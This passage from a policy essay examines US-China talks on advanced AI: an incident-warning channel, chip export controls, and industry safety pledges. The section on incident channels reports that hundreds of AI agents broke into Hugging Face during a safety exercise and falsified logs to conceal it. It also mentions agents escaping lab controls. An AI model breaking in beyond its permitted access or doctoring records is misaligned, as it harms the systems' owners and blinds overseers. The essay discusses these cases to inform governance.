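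The summit made that dialogue official. Each government published its own list of results, and the lists nearly match on AI. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

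| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Since American officials use "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, the two terms probably refer to the same systems.

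Neither list defines an incident or names the agencies that would run the channel. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48. Separately, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep them under human control. That would go further than September's exchange of views and would help with any later agreement. Two governments that measure a model's abilities differently will struggle to agree on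 when it has passed a limit, as American and Chinese regulators do in Plan A's scenario.

Bessent also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but there is little evidence that it did. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders talked for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship of strategic stability. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, found little else new in that account and no details of the plan (*APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging*, 2026). Washington had not yet published its own account.

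It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. The Korea Times had taken the White House's "next exchange" to mean the meeting between the presidents. If that is right, the round probably happened, because Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence. But the Chinese account of the summit and Bessent's comments the next day mention no separate session between officials or technical specialists, who would have to do the work Bessent had described.

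Some press reports claimed more agreement than either government did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is one, although it also reports that the leaders did not go into what superintelligence means. On AI safety, the official Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), contains only Xi's call for more communication and coordination. On 20 November Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, which suggests they had not yet settled on any.

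The G20 meeting will be at Trump's Doral resort, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Chips and minerals look more urgent there than AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, says China hopes to stop further export controls before the leaders meet. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January. The report mentions no planned agreement on AI.

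### How an incident channel would work

The channel might have to handle incidents like those of summer 2026. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

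If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, apparently American, covering their tracks. The Chinese government could reasonably have suspected American intelligence, and the US government could not have warned it because the developer did not know for another week or so. The channel would therefore have to let a government that thinks it is under attack ask questions, and let the other admit that it does not know the answer yet.

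To answer quickly, a government has to hear from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules were not designed for this. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The 15-day limit may be reasonable for a regulator studying trends, but it is far too long for a government trying to find out whether it is under attack.

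The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The imagined break-in would have called for a warning under Triolo's test as soon as anyone traced it, but might never have called for one under Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could overwhelm both sides with reports of minor incidents.

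The closest precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It covers accidents that may spread radioactive material across a border and affect safety in another country. Governments adopted it a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union announced only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. An AI incident can be harder to trace than a radioactive cloud, so a government may be more tempted to delay reporting it to see whether anyone notices.

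Suppose a government rates the harm from admitting an incident at 2, and the harm if its rival mistakes the incident for an attack at 100. It gains by giving a warning if it thinks the chance of such a mistake is above 2 per cent. The chance would often be that high for a break-in abroad, but hardly ever for an agent that escaped its controls inside a laboratory and was caught there. Self-interest therefore gives a government little reason to report such near misses, though they may contain the most useful evidence about whether people are losing control of AI.

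Triolo also expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions, to read logs and work out whether an agent had malfunctioned or was following orders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The victim may not know which it faces for the first few days. She thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

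Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A useful warning might include the time of the attack, the addresses it came from and whether the agents had stopped. A full explanation of how the agents got in could teach a rival the same technique or reveal unrepaired weaknesses. This is a smaller version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections, since a state may not be believed without proof that its explanation is innocent, and that proof may reveal too much. A state could also abuse the channel by reporting a deliberate attack as an accident.

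A channel also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel run by technicians might be less prone to such refusals than a line between ministers, and Triolo thinks it could stay useful when relations are tense.

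### What each government wants

Neither government has agreed to limit how large or capable its AI systems may become. They have not agreed to inspect data centres, count chips or otherwise check each other's claims, and doing so would make little sense without a limit.

Washington wants to reduce the shared dangers without giving up its lead. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent's argument against slowing down: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." That remark alone suggests a trust dilemma. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins". If he means it, the prize for racing alone may be large enough to make this a prisoner's dilemma, in which a verified Chinese pause would not be enough to make the United States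 stop.

Beijing talks more about safety than Washington does. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control, while Trump has dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But requiring human control doesn't limit how fast AI develops, and the Chinese list of September's results contains no offer to slow down. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, has said that China will never allow any country to dominate AI and is pushing ahead for that reason. He doesn't speak for the government, but like Bessent, he cites the other country's ambitions as the reason to continue.

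The two countries also disagree about who should write the rules. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China favoured an international institution under the United Nations, where it can expect support from many developing countries. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which could strengthen that support. The Trump administration has rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Bilateral talks avoid this dispute for now, and they suit Trump, who describes the United States and China as the only leading players. They may suit Beijing less well if other governments come to see them as a private arrangement.

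Analysts in both countries expect little more for now. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits would not change America's basic choice to compete. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

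Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Even this could be useful, because a government that learns its rival also fears losing control of AI has some reason to think the rival is more likely to hold back. However, the rival could be exaggerating its fears to get the other side to slow down.

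### Chip controls as leverage and as an obstacle

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rules restrict remote access as well as sales, so they affect Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad. According to Sinocism, they will also limit Chinese firms' ability to use manufacturers such as Samsung and TSMC to make chips of 16 nanometres and below, which include most advanced designs. A Chinese executive who buys data-centre capacity told the magazine Caixin that without the overseas sites China's AI model industry was in "a precarious position", because domestic chips still lag well behind Nvidia's.

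That reaction is the best evidence that the controls are leverage. Bessent's comment in May implies that American superiority keeps the talks going, and the controls help preserve that superiority. They also give Washington something valuable to trade. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, China could buy chips more easily, alongside limits and inspections. In Gan's model, a pause is hardest to sustain between near equals, so a wider gap could also make an agreement easier to keep.

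Chip controls give the United States leverage only if China can get them lifted by making a concession, and the United States has not said what China would have to do on AI safety. After the summit, Trump indicated the limits on advanced chips would stay, though he might allow sales of older generations. Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

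American politics makes it even harder to offer China relief from chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration. The curbs followed a scandal over alleged Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. China's foreign ministry called the allegations a smear. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections earlier that month and have signalled that they will press for strict chip controls. Beijing may therefore doubt that Trump could keep a promise to relax them.

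Chinese officials treat the controls as an obstacle. The foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China also has leverage. Chipmakers use gallium, germanium and antimony, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire in late November. He Weiwen, also of the Centre for China and Globalisation, told Global Times that Washington needed to remove the new source of friction to keep relations from getting worse. If each side answers the other's controls with its own, AI safety talks may become something either can suspend in protest.

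The controls preserve the American lead in the short run, but they could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Chips are easiest to track while they come from a few foreign suppliers, and rented computers in other countries are easier for outsiders to inspect than a data centre in China. Trump accepts that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell it any. Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributes to China's effort to make its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to account for chips from factories that only Beijing controls.

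### Pressure from inside the United States

Some people building AI in the United States have asked for more than the two governments are discussing. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

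The essay marks a change of emphasis from 2024, when Amodei hoped for a lasting democratic advantage in AI. A company can invite evaluators into its offices by itself, but it can't safely slow down unless its competitors do too. Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese companies could continue. Amodei's third step therefore depends on the kind of agreement that Trump and Xi have not discussed in public. Companies that are ahead also have a commercial interest in slowing everyone else, which gives both governments a reason to be wary of their advice. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied a few days later that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

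The administration responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

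The accord could still help the talks with China if auditors spot incidents sooner and companies share what they learn. But it gives Beijing no assurance about the pace of American AI development. A Chinese official would see companies promising good conduct to a president who wants them to win, and would be unable to verify either their promises or their conduct.

### A first step or a substitute for limits

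Optimists can point out that Cold War arms control also began modestly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later and limited their main nuclear forces in 1972. Sisson likewise thinks that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for further cooperation.

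The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but it did not produce those limits. SALT I had to wait for better satellites, and the two countries built thousands of weapons in the meantime. An AI incident channel would also reduce the risk of accidental war. In Fearon's terms, it would address private information by helping a government distinguish a runaway agent from an attack. It would not address the commitment problem, because a government's explanation of a past accident does not restrain what it will do with a more powerful system next year.

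The talks could replace limits on AI if they let both governments claim to be dealing with the danger while they keep racing. Bessent has already presented the understanding on military decisions as a major achievement that leaves competition untouched. But there is little evidence that the talks have displaced anything more ambitious. Neither government was offering a pause before the talks began, and ending them would not make a pause more likely.

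For now, the talks are better described as a first step in crisis management than towards limits. They would become more than that if the two governments built what a limit would also need, such as legal duties to report incidents, technical staff who know their counterparts, and shared tests for dangerous abilities. Bessent pointed to shared tests in his speech. A joint exercise based on the Hugging Face attack would be an easy way to start, because much of the information is already public and neither side would have to reveal a secret.
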